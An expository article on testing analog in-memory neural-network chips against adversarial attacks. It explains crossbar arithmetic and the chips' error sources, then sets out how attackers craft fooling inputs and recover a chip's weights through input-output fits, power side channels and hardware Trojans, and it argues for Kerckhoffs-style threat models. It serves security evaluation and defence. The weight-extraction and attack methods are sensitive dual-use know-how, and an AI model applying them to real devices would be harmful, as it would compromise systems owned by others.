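# Testing analog AI chips against adversarial attacks: what the attacker should be assumed to know

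## How analog chips compute and how neural networks are attacked

An analog inference chip runs a trained neural network by using physical quantities, such as electric current or light, to do the arithmetic that a digital processor does with binary numbers. These chips could save a lot of energy, but they compute slightly wrong results, and engineers have spent years trying to shrink the errors. Since 2020, several groups have reported that, because of these errors, malicious inputs that fool a network on exact digital hardware often fail to fool the same network on an analog chip. The amount of protection depends on what the attacker knows about the errors.

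### Multiplication on a grid of memory devices

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplication. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a table of weights (a matrix) fixed by training, applies a simple function to the results and passes them to the next layer. A digital processor keeps the weights in a separate memory and fetches them repeatedly. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) identifies this movement of data as a key source of wasted energy in neural-network hardware. Analog chips avoid moving the weights by multiplying inside the memory that stores them.

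The usual way to do so is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory device at every crossing. Each device has a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it, and that conductance stands for one weight. The input numbers arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the device at row $i$ and column $j$ passes a current of $V_i G_{ij}$, its voltage times its conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that meet on a column wire add up. The total current on column $j$ is therefore, as Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, write it,

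$$I_j = \sum_i V_i G_{ij}$$

which is one entry of the matrix-vector product. Every column produces its entry at the same moment, so the whole multiplication takes one step.

Take a crossbar with two rows and two columns. The voltages are 0.3 V and 0.2 V, and the conductances, in microsiemens, are $G_{11}=10$, $G_{12}=20$, $G_{21}=30$ and $G_{22}=10$. The exact currents, in microamperes, are

$$I_1 = 0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 30 = 9, \qquad I_2 = 0.3 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 10 = 8.$$

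Now suppose that $G_{12}$ came out 5% too low, at 19 instead of 20. The first column still gives 9, but the second gives $0.3 \times 19 + 0.2 \times 10 = 7.7$, which is 3.75% too low. The error also depends on the input. With no voltage on the first row, the faulty device would pass no current and the result would be exact. In a real network, the wrong current then goes into the next layer, which adds its own errors.

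A conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually give each weight at least two devices, one for its positive component and one for its negative component. Digital-to-analog converters turn the input numbers into voltages, and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) turn the column currents back into numbers. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) describes this arrangement for a standard crossbar. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ADC wall", where converting the currents uses more energy and chip area than the analog computation.

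### The main technologies

Resistive memory stores a weight in a conducting filament that forms and dissolves inside an insulating material; a wider filament conducts better. Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well as a crystal and badly when its atoms are disordered, and current pulses set the size of the disordered region. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial for IBM's open-source simulator of analog chips, describes phase-change memory as arguably the most mature of the resistive types. Optical processors, another family, carry the inputs as light and use optical components to weight and sum them.

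Each core of the 64-core chip, which IBM calls HERMES, holds a phase-change crossbar of 256 by 256 weights, for about 4.2 million weights in all. The chip's peak efficiency is 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt in a fast reading mode, but Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their accuracy experiments in a more precise mode that is about four times less efficient. The simulator tutorial cites a projection of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor for a complete analog accelerator that combines many such cores with digital units. For optical chips, *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists figures from about 10 trillion operations per second per watt for hybrid chips to about a million trillion for neuromorphic photonics. The upper figure is better read as an aspiration, because it is so far above anything measured on HERMES.

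In return for these savings, analog chips give up some flexibility and accuracy. Memory that computes supports only a limited set of operations, whereas an ordinary processor can carry out any calculation (Antolini, Zavalloni and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing*).

### Four kinds of deviation

A non-ideality is any physical effect that makes an analog chip's output differ from the exact mathematical result. The two properties that matter most to an attacker are whether the effect repeats from one run to the next and whether another chip of the same design shares it. These properties divide non-idealities into four kinds.

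Systematic error depends on the design and the input, and is the same on every run. The wires of a crossbar have some resistance, so part of the voltage is lost before it reaches the far devices (this is called IR drop, after the formula for voltage). The current then depends on all the voltages and conductances at once, so the simple sum above is no longer exact. The error depends heavily on the crossbar's size and materials. In circuit simulations by Roy and colleagues, the output of a 64 by 64 crossbar fell short of the ideal by 26% on average when its devices had a resistance of 100 kilohms in their conducting state, but by only 7% at 300 kilohms. Rounding in the converters is also systematic, because the same current always rounds to the same number.

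Programming error arises when the chip's owner writes the weights. Each device misses its target conductance by a random amount, which then stays fixed. The 5% fault in the small example is a programming error. These errors differ from chip to chip and change when a chip is reprogrammed. Researchers usually model them by drawing each written conductance from a bell curve centred on the target, with a width that depends on the target. HERMES reduces the errors by writing, reading back and correcting each device up to 30 times.

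Read noise is a random deviation that changes each time the chip computes. In simulations calibrated on real devices, *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) puts it at about 2% of the stored conductance for phase-change memory and 1% for resistive memory. Read noise is not perfectly distinct from the other kinds of deviation, because some electrical noise fluctuates so slowly that it stays nearly constant over many computations.

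Drift is the slow change of the stored conductances after programming. It is strongest in phase-change memory, where it follows

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

with $G(t_0)$ the conductance at a reference time $t_0$ and $\nu$ a small exponent. If $\nu$ were 0.05, a device would lose about 11% of its conductance each time its age grew tenfold. If every device drifted alike, multiplying the output by a single number would repair the damage, and chips do apply such a correction. But $\nu$ varies from device to device, so some of the error remains and grows.

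To measure how much each source contributes to the total error, Le Gallo and colleagues wrote random weights to all 64 cores, sent 2,048 random input vectors through each core, and calculated which weights would best explain the measured outputs. The difference between those weights and the intended ones is approximately the programming error. When they wrote each weight to a single device, this error made up nearly all of the total. With two devices per weight, it shrank, and the remaining error (from read noise, IR drop, and uneven converters) became noticeable. The chip was about as precise as a digital chip with three- to four-bit weights.

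A network can tolerate this imprecision. Before programming the chip, the IBM group had trained its network in software with artificial noise on the weights, which is called hardware-aware training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the chip then classified 92.81% of the test images correctly, against 93.67% in software. Generic noise during training was enough for this network, which is in tension with the view of Ulmann and colleagues that a model must be trained, or at least fine-tuned, on the specific system that will run it. They are right, though, that two chips holding nominally the same network hold slightly different ones. Better devices may also reduce the errors. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) reports a new phase-change cell with suppressed drift and read noise and a precision above five bits, so far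 in a prototype array of 10 by 10.

### Inputs that fool a network

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. To a person, a doctored photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, while the network reports a yield sign. The definition in Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, makes this exact. Let $f_k(x)$ be the score that the network gives to class $k$ for input $x$, and let $y$ be the correct class. Then $\hat{x}$ is adversarial if

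$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon.$$

The first condition means that a wrong class gets the highest score. The second means that no input value has changed by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The change can also be measured in other ways, such as by its overall length. The altered image must also be valid. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker make each colour value of each pixel up to eight steps brighter or darker.

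How an attacker searches for such an input depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can calculate anything from them. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers, which may be a full list of scores or just the winning label.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard white-box attack. It uses the gradient of the loss, a list that gives, for each input value, how fast the network's error would grow if that value rose. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

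$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, and $x^t$ the altered input after $t$ steps. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves each input value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ brings any value that has left the allowed set $S$ around the original input back into it. The attacker repeats this, often from several random starting points. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is one reason PGD became a common benchmark. PGD needs a good gradient, but an analog chip built for inference cannot provide one. The attacker has to calculate it from a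 software copy of the network, which may not match the chip.

Square attack is a random search that uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients. It first covers the image with vertical stripes that change the pixels by the full amount allowed, $\varepsilon$. It then picks a square at a random position and sets the change there to plus or minus $\varepsilon$ in each colour channel. It keeps the square if the correct class's lead over its nearest rival shrinks, and discards it otherwise. The attack repeats this with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule, until it succeeds or runs out of queries, typically after 10,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed it partly to test defences that seem strong only because their gradients are misleading.

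A third route is to build the attack on a substitute network. Inputs that fool one network often fool another trained for the same task, an effect called transfer. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used transfer against a network hosted by the company MetaMind that gave them only labels. They started with a small set of images, had the target label them, and trained a substitute network on the results. Then they altered the images in the directions that changed the substitute's output fastest, had the target label the new images, and trained the substitute again. Finally, they computed adversarial inputs on the substitute, whose weights they knew, and sent them to the target, which misclassified 84.24% of them. Transfer also works against other kinds of classifier. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and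 Goodfellow (2016) fooled commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time after only 800 queries.

The two kinds of access are harder to separate on analog hardware. In one scenario from Roy and colleagues, the white-box attacker has every weight of the network as designed, but assumes exact digital arithmetic and knows nothing about the crossbar. The attacker therefore has only an approximation of the network that the chip runs.

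### Measuring success

Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that the attack turns wrong. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) argues that analog chips resist attack by their nature. It uses attack success rate because analog chips make more mistakes even without an attacker. Suppose a digital processor classifies 920 of 1,000 images correctly and an analog chip 840, and that after an attack 230 and 210 of these are still right. Robust accuracy is 23% on the processor and 21% on the chip, which makes the chip look weaker, but the attack success rate is 75% on both.

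Both numbers depend on the attack as well as the network, and a better attack can only lower the robust accuracy. The small crossbar from the beginning shows how much the attack can matter. Suppose its two currents are the scores of two classes. On exact hardware, the input of 0.3 V and 0.2 V gives scores of 9 and 8, so it belongs to class 1. An attacker may change each voltage by up to 0.05 V. Calculating with the exact conductances, the attacker raises the first voltage and lowers the second, stopping as soon as the answer flips, at 0.34 V and 0.16 V, where the scores are 8.2 and 8.4. On the chip whose $G_{12}$ is 19, the second score is only 8.06, so the answer is still class 1 and the attack fails.

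The attack failed even though its budget of 0.05 V allowed a change that fools the chip. At 0.35 V and 0.15 V, the chip gives 8.0 and 8.15 and answers class 2. An attacker who knew about the faulty device, or who had tried a few inputs on the chip, would have found this. With a budget of 0.04 V, no permitted change fools this chip on this input, so the attack would have failed whatever the attacker knew. A table of results would show the same failed attack in both cases, so readers could not tell from it whether the network was robust or the attacker lacked information.

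## What an attacker can learn about a chip's errors

The attacker in the small example failed because they did not know the true conductance of one device. In the survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026) observe that studies of memory devices often report variability, noise or robustness without defining what the attacker knows or can access. But the engineers who build analog chips routinely measure most of the chips' errors, because they could not calibrate the chips otherwise. How much an attacker can learn depends on the kind of error and on the attacker's access to the chip.

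| Deviation | Where an attacker can learn it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic error | The design, or another chip of the same design | Whatever the attacker's model of the circuit leaves out |
| Programming error | Only the target chip, since its last programming | Errors too small to measure |
| Drift | The target chip, measured again from time to time | Changes since the last measurement |
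| Read noise | Any chip of the same design, as a distribution | The value in the next run |

### Systematic error

All chips of the same design have the same systematic error, so an attacker can learn it without access to the target chip. The attacker can calculate the rounding error from the number of bits in the converters, but voltage loss along the wires is harder to work out.

Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *GENIEx*, trained a small neural network to predict this error. They ran a circuit simulator on crossbars of up to 64 by 64 devices, with many combinations of voltages $V$ and conductances $G$, and recorded the output currents. The network then learned the ratio

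$$f_R(V,G) = \frac{I_{\text{ideal}}}{I_{\text{non-ideal}}}.$$

For a 64 by 64 crossbar, the neural network takes 64 voltages and 4,096 conductances and returns one ratio per column. Dividing the exact current by this ratio gives the predicted current for the crossbar. If the exact current is 9 microamperes and the ratio is 1.2, the predicted current is 7.5 microamperes. Chakraborty and colleagues chose the ratio because neural networks approximate multiplication poorly, and the exact product is easy to calculate separately.

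At a supply voltage of 0.25 V, the network's prediction error was seven times smaller than that of a conventional formula, which covers the resistance of the wires but not the uneven response of the devices and transistors. At 0.5 V, it was almost 13 times smaller. The errors were measured against the circuit simulator, not a real chip, though Chakraborty and colleagues write that the method can also learn from measurements.

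GENIEx is a neural network that was built to help designers predict a chip's accuracy, but an attacker could also calculate gradients through it and use it as part of a proxy model. Lammie and colleagues decided against emulators of this kind for their own experiments because such emulators need a lot of data from the specific chip. That objection applies to an emulator fitted to one chip's measurements, but GENIEx was trained on simulations and takes the conductances as an input, so one trained copy could work for every chip of the design. The attacker still has to supply the conductances, and if they use the intended values instead of the real ones, the prediction will miss the programming error.

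### Averaging repeated readings

To learn the programming errors, the attacker has to measure the target itself, where read noise blurs every reading.

The usual remedy is to repeat the measurement. If each reading is the true value plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ readings has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

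Averaging 100 readings reduces read noise from 5% to 0.5%. In the small crossbar, the faulty device had a conductance of 19 microsiemens instead of 20. A single reading would scatter by about 0.95 microsiemens around 19, too much for an attacker to reliably distinguish 19 from 20. The average of 100 readings would scatter by only 0.095, which makes the fault obvious. Each further tenfold improvement in precision takes a hundred times as many readings.

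The formula assumes that the noise in each reading is independent, which is only partly true of phase-change memory. Lammie and colleagues list two slower kinds of noise: 1/f noise, which is stronger at lower frequencies, and random telegraph noise, in which a device jumps between levels and stays at each for a while. If a fifth of the noise variance comes from fluctuations too slow to change during the measurement, 100 quick readings leave an error of 2.3% instead of 0.5%, and more quick readings cannot bring it below 2.2%. Spacing the readings out would help, but the device drifts in the meantime. Slow fluctuations matter less to an attacker who uses the result immediately, because they act like fixed errors until they change.

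An attacker can average repeated runs to learn the centre and spread of the noise, but not its value in the next run. For example, the attacker may know that a device averages 19 and usually falls within 1 of that, but not its exact value when the chip processes the altered image.

### Recovering the weights from inputs and outputs

A finished chip may not let an outsider read its devices one at a time. An attacker who can see what goes into a crossbar and what comes out can calculate the conductances instead. The second column of the small crossbar has two unknown conductances, $a$ and $b$. Inputs of 0.3 V and 0.2 V give 7.7 microamperes, and inputs of 0.1 V and 0.4 V give 5.9, so

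$$0.3a + 0.2b = 7.7, \qquad 0.1a + 0.4b = 5.9.$$

The only solution is $a = 19$ and $b = 10$, which exposes the faulty device.

On a real chip, noise makes the equations disagree slightly. The remedy is to collect many more equations than there are unknowns and find the conductances that fit them best. Lammie and colleagues write this as

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{\hat{G}} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \lVert \hat{G}x_b - \tilde{y}_b \rVert_2,$$

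where $x_b$ is the $b$-th input vector, $\tilde{y}_b$ the noisy output that the chip returned for it, and $B$ the number of inputs. (Ordinary least squares also squares each distance before adding.) They used 2,000 random inputs for each crossbar of IBM's HERMES chip, where every column has 256 unknown weights. In the ideal case, if the noise in each output were 5% of the outputs' typical size, that many inputs would determine each weight to within about 2% of the weights' typical size. This is well below the programming errors of a chip with roughly four-bit precision.

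Engineers developed this kind of fit to diagnose and program chips. Le Gallo and colleagues used it to diagnose the errors of HERMES. In *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores* (2023), Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues used it to program the weights, sending in random inputs and reducing the error of the whole multiplication. This removed the need for high-resolution converters to read the small conductances of single cells, and it raised the accuracy of a network on two real phase-change cores by 1.26%.

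The fit returns effective weights, the weights that best match the crossbar's behavior. They include the programming error and any systematic error that acts like a changed weight, but omit read noise, most of the voltage loss and the uneven response of the converters. On HERMES, the omitted effects seem to matter little. When Le Gallo and colleagues simulated their image classifier with only the measured weight errors and 8-bit rounding, its accuracy nearly matched the chip's. But a software copy with the same overall accuracy may still classify individual images differently from the chip, particularly images close to the boundary between two classes, where adversarial inputs usually lie.

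The method needs the inputs and outputs of every layer, not just those of the whole network. Lammie and colleagues had them because the chip's software stores them, and they used the recovered weights to attack the chip. They suggest that an outsider could probe the voltages at the converters or infer the values from a side channel (a physical trace of the computation, such as power use). The outsider would not have to choose the inputs, because the chip receives many during normal operation. Lammie and colleagues did not try this, and normal inputs would probably be less informative than random ones. For example, if a row always receives zero volts, its conductances don't affect the outputs, so no fit can recover them. The same principle applies beyond crossbars, including to the hidden matrix of an optical processor.

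An attacker who has the chip may be able to learn its errors faster by reading its cells directly. The *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) describes extracting individual weights with microscopic probes, and warns that an attacker may be able to use the crossbar's own circuitry to read cells that probes cannot reach. HERMES has such circuitry, since it reads each device back while writing it. Designers can lock this access after programming. Probing can also damage neighbouring cells.

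Another branch of hardware security relies on manufacturing variation being readable. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (Tisha and Guin, 2025) reviews physically unclonable functions, circuits that turn the random variation of a chip's devices into a fingerprint. The fingerprint is useful because nobody can predict it from the design, yet the chip's owner can read it repeatedly. Programming errors also have both properties, so being hard to guess does not make them hard to measure.

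### How long a measurement lasts

Recovered weights go out of date as the devices drift, but more slowly as the chip ages. Under the drift law with an exponent of 0.05, a device programmed one day ago loses another 1% of its conductance in about five hours, while one programmed 100 days ago takes about 22 days to lose as much. Since the chip corrects for the loss that all devices share, the attacker only has to track the differences between them, which grow more slowly.

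Lammie and colleagues handled drift by repeating the fit when needed. Reprogramming is a bigger setback for the attacker because it makes the old measurements useless. An owner could exploit this by reprogramming often, but that would wear the devices and take the chip out of service each time.

### Attacks that know only the distribution

An attacker who cannot measure the target chip may still know how large its errors typically are. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case in simulation. The attacker has all the trained weights but cannot read the conductances on the chip. The attack is model inversion, which uses the network to reconstruct a typical input for a class, such as a face or a handwritten digit. The simulated hardware is resistive memory running spiking networks, which pass information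 as brief pulses.

Moving the network from exact software to the simulated chip made almost no difference. Classification accuracy fell from 96.31% to 95.9%. For one digit, the similarity between the reconstruction and a real image fell from 0.368 to 0.360, where 1 means identical. Stronger noise on the weights reduced the similarity by 35.7%, but it also lowered accuracy to 78.9%. Some faults helped the attacker. For example, a shift in the level at which the simulated neurons fire raised the similarity by 51.8%.

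The attack accounted for random errors by averaging its gradients over several simulated draws of the hardware. Going from one draw to 20 gave the attacker more knowledge of the noise but raised the similarity only modestly, from 0.299 to 0.326. Computing time rose roughly in proportion to the number of draws, from 39 to 758 seconds.

These results are evidence against the idea that variation between devices automatically keeps information safe. They are weaker evidence about adversarial inputs, because a blurred reconstruction can still reveal information, while an adversarial input has to cross the precise decision boundary of the particular chip.

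### What leaks without direct access

A crossbar's supply current depends on its voltages and conductances, so a recording of its power use (a power trace) carries information about both. *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) shows, using simulated traces, that an attacker who can measure power but knows nothing about the network beforehand can work out the type, order and size of its layers. An attacker needs this structure before building any proxy model, but the attack does not reveal the network's weights.

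Sapui (2026), in *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, went on to the weights. He simulated crossbars of resistive and magnetic memory and an attacker who records their power use. Variation between devices and random telegraph noise did not hide the weights. They left patterns in the power traces that depended on the stored data and helped to reveal it. The number of traces needed follows roughly

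$$N \approx \frac{z^2}{\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the power that the attacker predicts for a guessed weight and the power measured, and $z$ is a confidence threshold, which Sapui sets at 5. A correlation of 0.5 requires about 100 traces, and a correlation of 0.1 about 2,500. The first layer leaked the most. Deeper layers were harder to read because the function applied after each layer compresses the signal.

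Sapui's general argument, that tolerance of noise does not give resistance to a targeted physical attack, is persuasive because the two properties concern different things. A network tolerates noise if random errors in many devices rarely change its answer. This tolerance does not limit what an attacker can learn by repeatedly measuring one part of the chip. The dissertation includes experiments on real hardware, but they involve programmable digital chips and magnetic memory chips that store encryption keys. All its evidence on analog multiplication comes from simulations.

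Reading weights from power traces may be harder in practice. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a simulation study of neural networks in general, points out that earlier attacks of this type mostly assume unlimited physical access to the target. The attack it examines recovers weights in the order the network uses them, so a mistake in one can spoil later estimates. The power readings that a processor makes available to software may also be too coarse to reveal any weights.

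A hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that someone adds during design or manufacture, can make it much easier to recover a chip's weights from its power use. *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) simulates a Trojan that silences most of the chip so that the power trace reflects one device at a time. The attack recovered over 90% of the weights in most configurations, but only 64.1% in one with a low-resolution converter. It assumes a lot of access, since someone in the supply chain must plant the circuit, and an accomplice must know the network's structure, buy a chip, activate the Trojan and record the power use.

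Wu and colleagues wanted to copy the network, and approximate weights are enough for that. With 5-bit converters, the copy's accuracy was always within 2.65% of the original's. Finding programming errors takes more precision. A 5-bit converter distinguishes only 32 levels, each about 3% of its range, and designers set that range for the combined current of many devices. Many programming errors would be too small to move the converter's reading from one level to another. So a high rate of weight recovery does not mean that the attacker has learned how this chip differs from other chips of the same design.

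Chip designers can try to disguise a chip's power use. Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi (2026), in *ARMOR-IMC*, simulated an analog chip that classifies handwritten digits, and found that its average power ranged from 4.60 to 4.68 watts depending on the digit. Adding a fixed amount of power for each input to even out the total reduced the variation by more than 96%, but left a repeatable pattern that an attacker could find by averaging. They therefore added a new random amount, between 0.2 and 0.4 watts, on each run. They did not test this against an attack, and averaging should still work, though it would take longer. The random power has a standard deviation of about 0.058 watts, and averaging 100 runs of the same input would reduce that to about 0.006 watts, far less than the difference between some digits.

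### The defenders' reply

Lammie and colleagues argue that attacking an analog chip is much harder than attacking a digital one. Building an accurate model of noisy hardware takes time and expertise, and the attacker may not have access to the necessary signals. An attack that runs on the chip itself is slow, because each new input depends on the chip's output for the last one, and the conductances drift while the attack runs. The adversarial inputs are also specific to one chip, so they are not useful for attacking many chips at once.

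Most of the delay comes from searching for adversarial inputs rather than measuring the weights. In its precise mode, HERMES peaks at 16.1 trillion operations per second. At that rate, all 64 cores could finish the 2,000 multiplications for the fit in about a millisecond. Moving the data on and off the chip would take longer, but an attacker with the right connection could repeat the fit often enough to keep up with drift, especially on a chip programmed months ago.

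A better argument, at least for programming error, is that the errors are specific to one chip. Someone who wants to fool a million cameras gains little from knowing which devices are faulty in one of them. But systematic error is the same in all of them, so an attacker could study it by buying one camera. An attacker may also care about only one particular camera, and could then benefit from knowing its errors.

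The attacker's hardest problem is access. The recovery of effective weights on a real phase-change chip relied on the owner's software. Sapui and Wu and colleagues extracted weights from power traces, but only in simulation. An outsider would have to obtain every layer's inputs and outputs from a working product precisely enough to reveal errors of a few percent. A manufacturer can make this difficult by locking the programming interface and keeping the signals between layers inside the package.

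## What a fair threat model assumes about the attacker

A locked interface stops only some attackers, so anyone testing a defence must first decide which attackers it has to stop. Security researchers call a written version of this decision a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, no experiment could show that a claim of robustness is false.

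A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For an analog chip, it helps to split the capabilities into the changes the attacker may make, the attacker's access to the hardware, and a budget of queries, time and money. For example, a complete threat model might say that the attacker wants one particular camera to misread a stop sign as anything else, and may alter each colour value by up to 8/255. The attacker knows the network's weights and the chip's design, and can show the camera 10,000 images and see the resulting scores, but cannot open the camera. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ask for claims about this precise, partly because terms like "white-box" and "grey-box" mean different things in different papers.

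Only the goal and the permitted changes determine which inputs count as successful attacks. Carlini and colleagues give a common measure of worst-case robustness, which is essentially

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right].$$

For each input $x$ with correct class $y$, the formula takes the largest loss $L$ that any altered input $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ can cause in the network $f$, then averages these losses over all inputs. The formula does not include the attacker's knowledge, which, like access and effort, affects only how close a real attack comes to the maximum. A failed attack by a badly informed attacker therefore leaves the maximum unknown.

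### Altered inputs and altered weights

A threat model must also specify which part of the system the attacker alters. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks on AI chips that change the input, the training data, the supply voltage, the clock or the sensor, as well as attacks that only observe. A defence against one of these may do nothing against another.

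*The Unlikely Hero*, a photonic study by Lu and colleagues, assumes an attacker who changes the chip's weights and leaves its inputs alone. Its subtitle, which calls the non-idealities of photonic chips "Built-in Adversarial Defenders", is easy to misread as a claim about adversarial inputs. The weights are stored as binary numbers in electronic memory until the chip encodes them as light. The attacker flips up to 100 of those bits, using gradients to choose the flips that do the most damage. In a four-bit weight, flipping the top bit can turn −3 into 5.

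Lu and colleagues store the most sensitive weights in unary form, where the number of ones gives the value, so one flipped bit changes the weight by only one step. A second mechanism finds altered weights after an attack and locks them. Together, they kept accuracy near its ideal level while using less than 3% extra memory. But storing weights in unary doesn't change their values, so the network computes the same function, and an altered image that fooled it before will still fool it.

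The study's threat model excludes altered images but otherwise assumes a strong attacker, who knows the network and all its weights and can run gradient calculations on the chip. The study is therefore good evidence about flipped weights but no evidence about altered images. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it falls within the threat model the defender stated, so fooling this chip with an altered image would not count as a break.

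Attacks on the hardware can still help someone who wants to alter inputs. *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) describes an attacker with physical access who aims a laser at chosen cells of a crossbar, either to change the stored weights or to infer them. The attacker could then use the inferred weights directly in a proxy model.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

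The usual rule for what an attacker should be assumed to know comes from military telegraphy. In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs (1883) set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that the correspondents can remember the key without notes and change it when they like. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle combines the two by requiring that a system stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system", according to Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*.

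By "secrecy", Kerckhoffs meant secrecy of the material part of the system, such as tables, codebooks and mechanical devices, rather than of the key. He objected that too many people hold these things. Even if none of them is corrupt, any battle in which one of them takes part may expose the secret. He recalls that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to accept only a system that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries could copy.

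Nearly a century later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included the same idea in their design principles for computers, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and called it "open design". An open mechanism lets many reviewers look for mistakes and lets a sceptical buyer check it. They add that keeping a widely distributed system secret is unrealistic. An analog chip in a consumer product would be such a system.

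Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to neural networks. They say the tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and they treat resistance to an attacker who does not know the defence exists as a bare minimum. Athalye and colleagues would let a defender keep some things secret, including the weights, but in any compelling threat model the attacker should at least know the network's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing, so a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

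When the defence is an analog chip's physical behaviour, knowing how the defence works means knowing the chip's design and the usual size of its errors. Query access means being able to query the chip. In their tests without hardware knowledge, Roy and colleagues let the black-box attacker query the network on exact digital hardware and see its scores, but not query the crossbar. Such an attacker is rare in practice, because a remote user of a product would be querying the chip and would get answers that include its errors.

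### Whether an error can serve as a key

A defender can accept Kerckhoffs's principle and reply that the chip's errors are the key. Carlini and colleagues allow secrets of this kind if the defender can replace them efficiently and no one can extract them by querying the system. Cryptographic keys are also chosen at random by their owner, who can estimate how much work it would take to recover them. A 128-bit key, for instance, takes about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ guesses on average if no method is better than guessing.

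| Secret | Drawn at random | Replaceable | Known cost of recovery | Hidden in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key | Yes | Yes | Yes, from its length | Yes, in a sound system |
| Systematic error | No | Only with a new design | Low: a simulation or one chip | No |
| Programming error | Yes, around a known target | By reprogramming | No established minimum | No |
| Read noise | Yes | New on each run | No way to predict most of it | Yes, except for slow fluctuations |

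Systematic error fails every test for a secret key. It comes from the chip's wires, devices and converters, so it is comparable to the codebooks and mechanical devices Kerckhoffs wrote about. The designers and the factory have the information needed to calculate it, and every buyer has a physical copy. If that information leaked, the manufacturer would have to redesign the chip.

Programming error is a more plausible key because it is random and differs between chips. Its main weakness is that an attacker can infer it from the chip's inputs and outputs. Carlini and colleagues give a similar example of a bad secret, in which a defender adds one fixed random vector to every output of a network and the attacker finds it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Someone who can see a crossbar's inputs and outputs can find its faulty devices in much the same way. A user who sees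 only the network's final answers learns the combined effect of the errors, and learns it more slowly.

The effort needed to recover programming errors is also less certain than the effort needed to guess a cipher key. IBM's researchers used 2,000 random inputs per crossbar, so a well-placed attacker needs no more than about that many, but their result does not establish a minimum. Recovering only some of the errors also helps the attacker. A proxy model with a tenth of them still unknown is much closer to the chip than one with none corrected, whereas a cipher key with a tenth of its bits wrong decrypts nothing.

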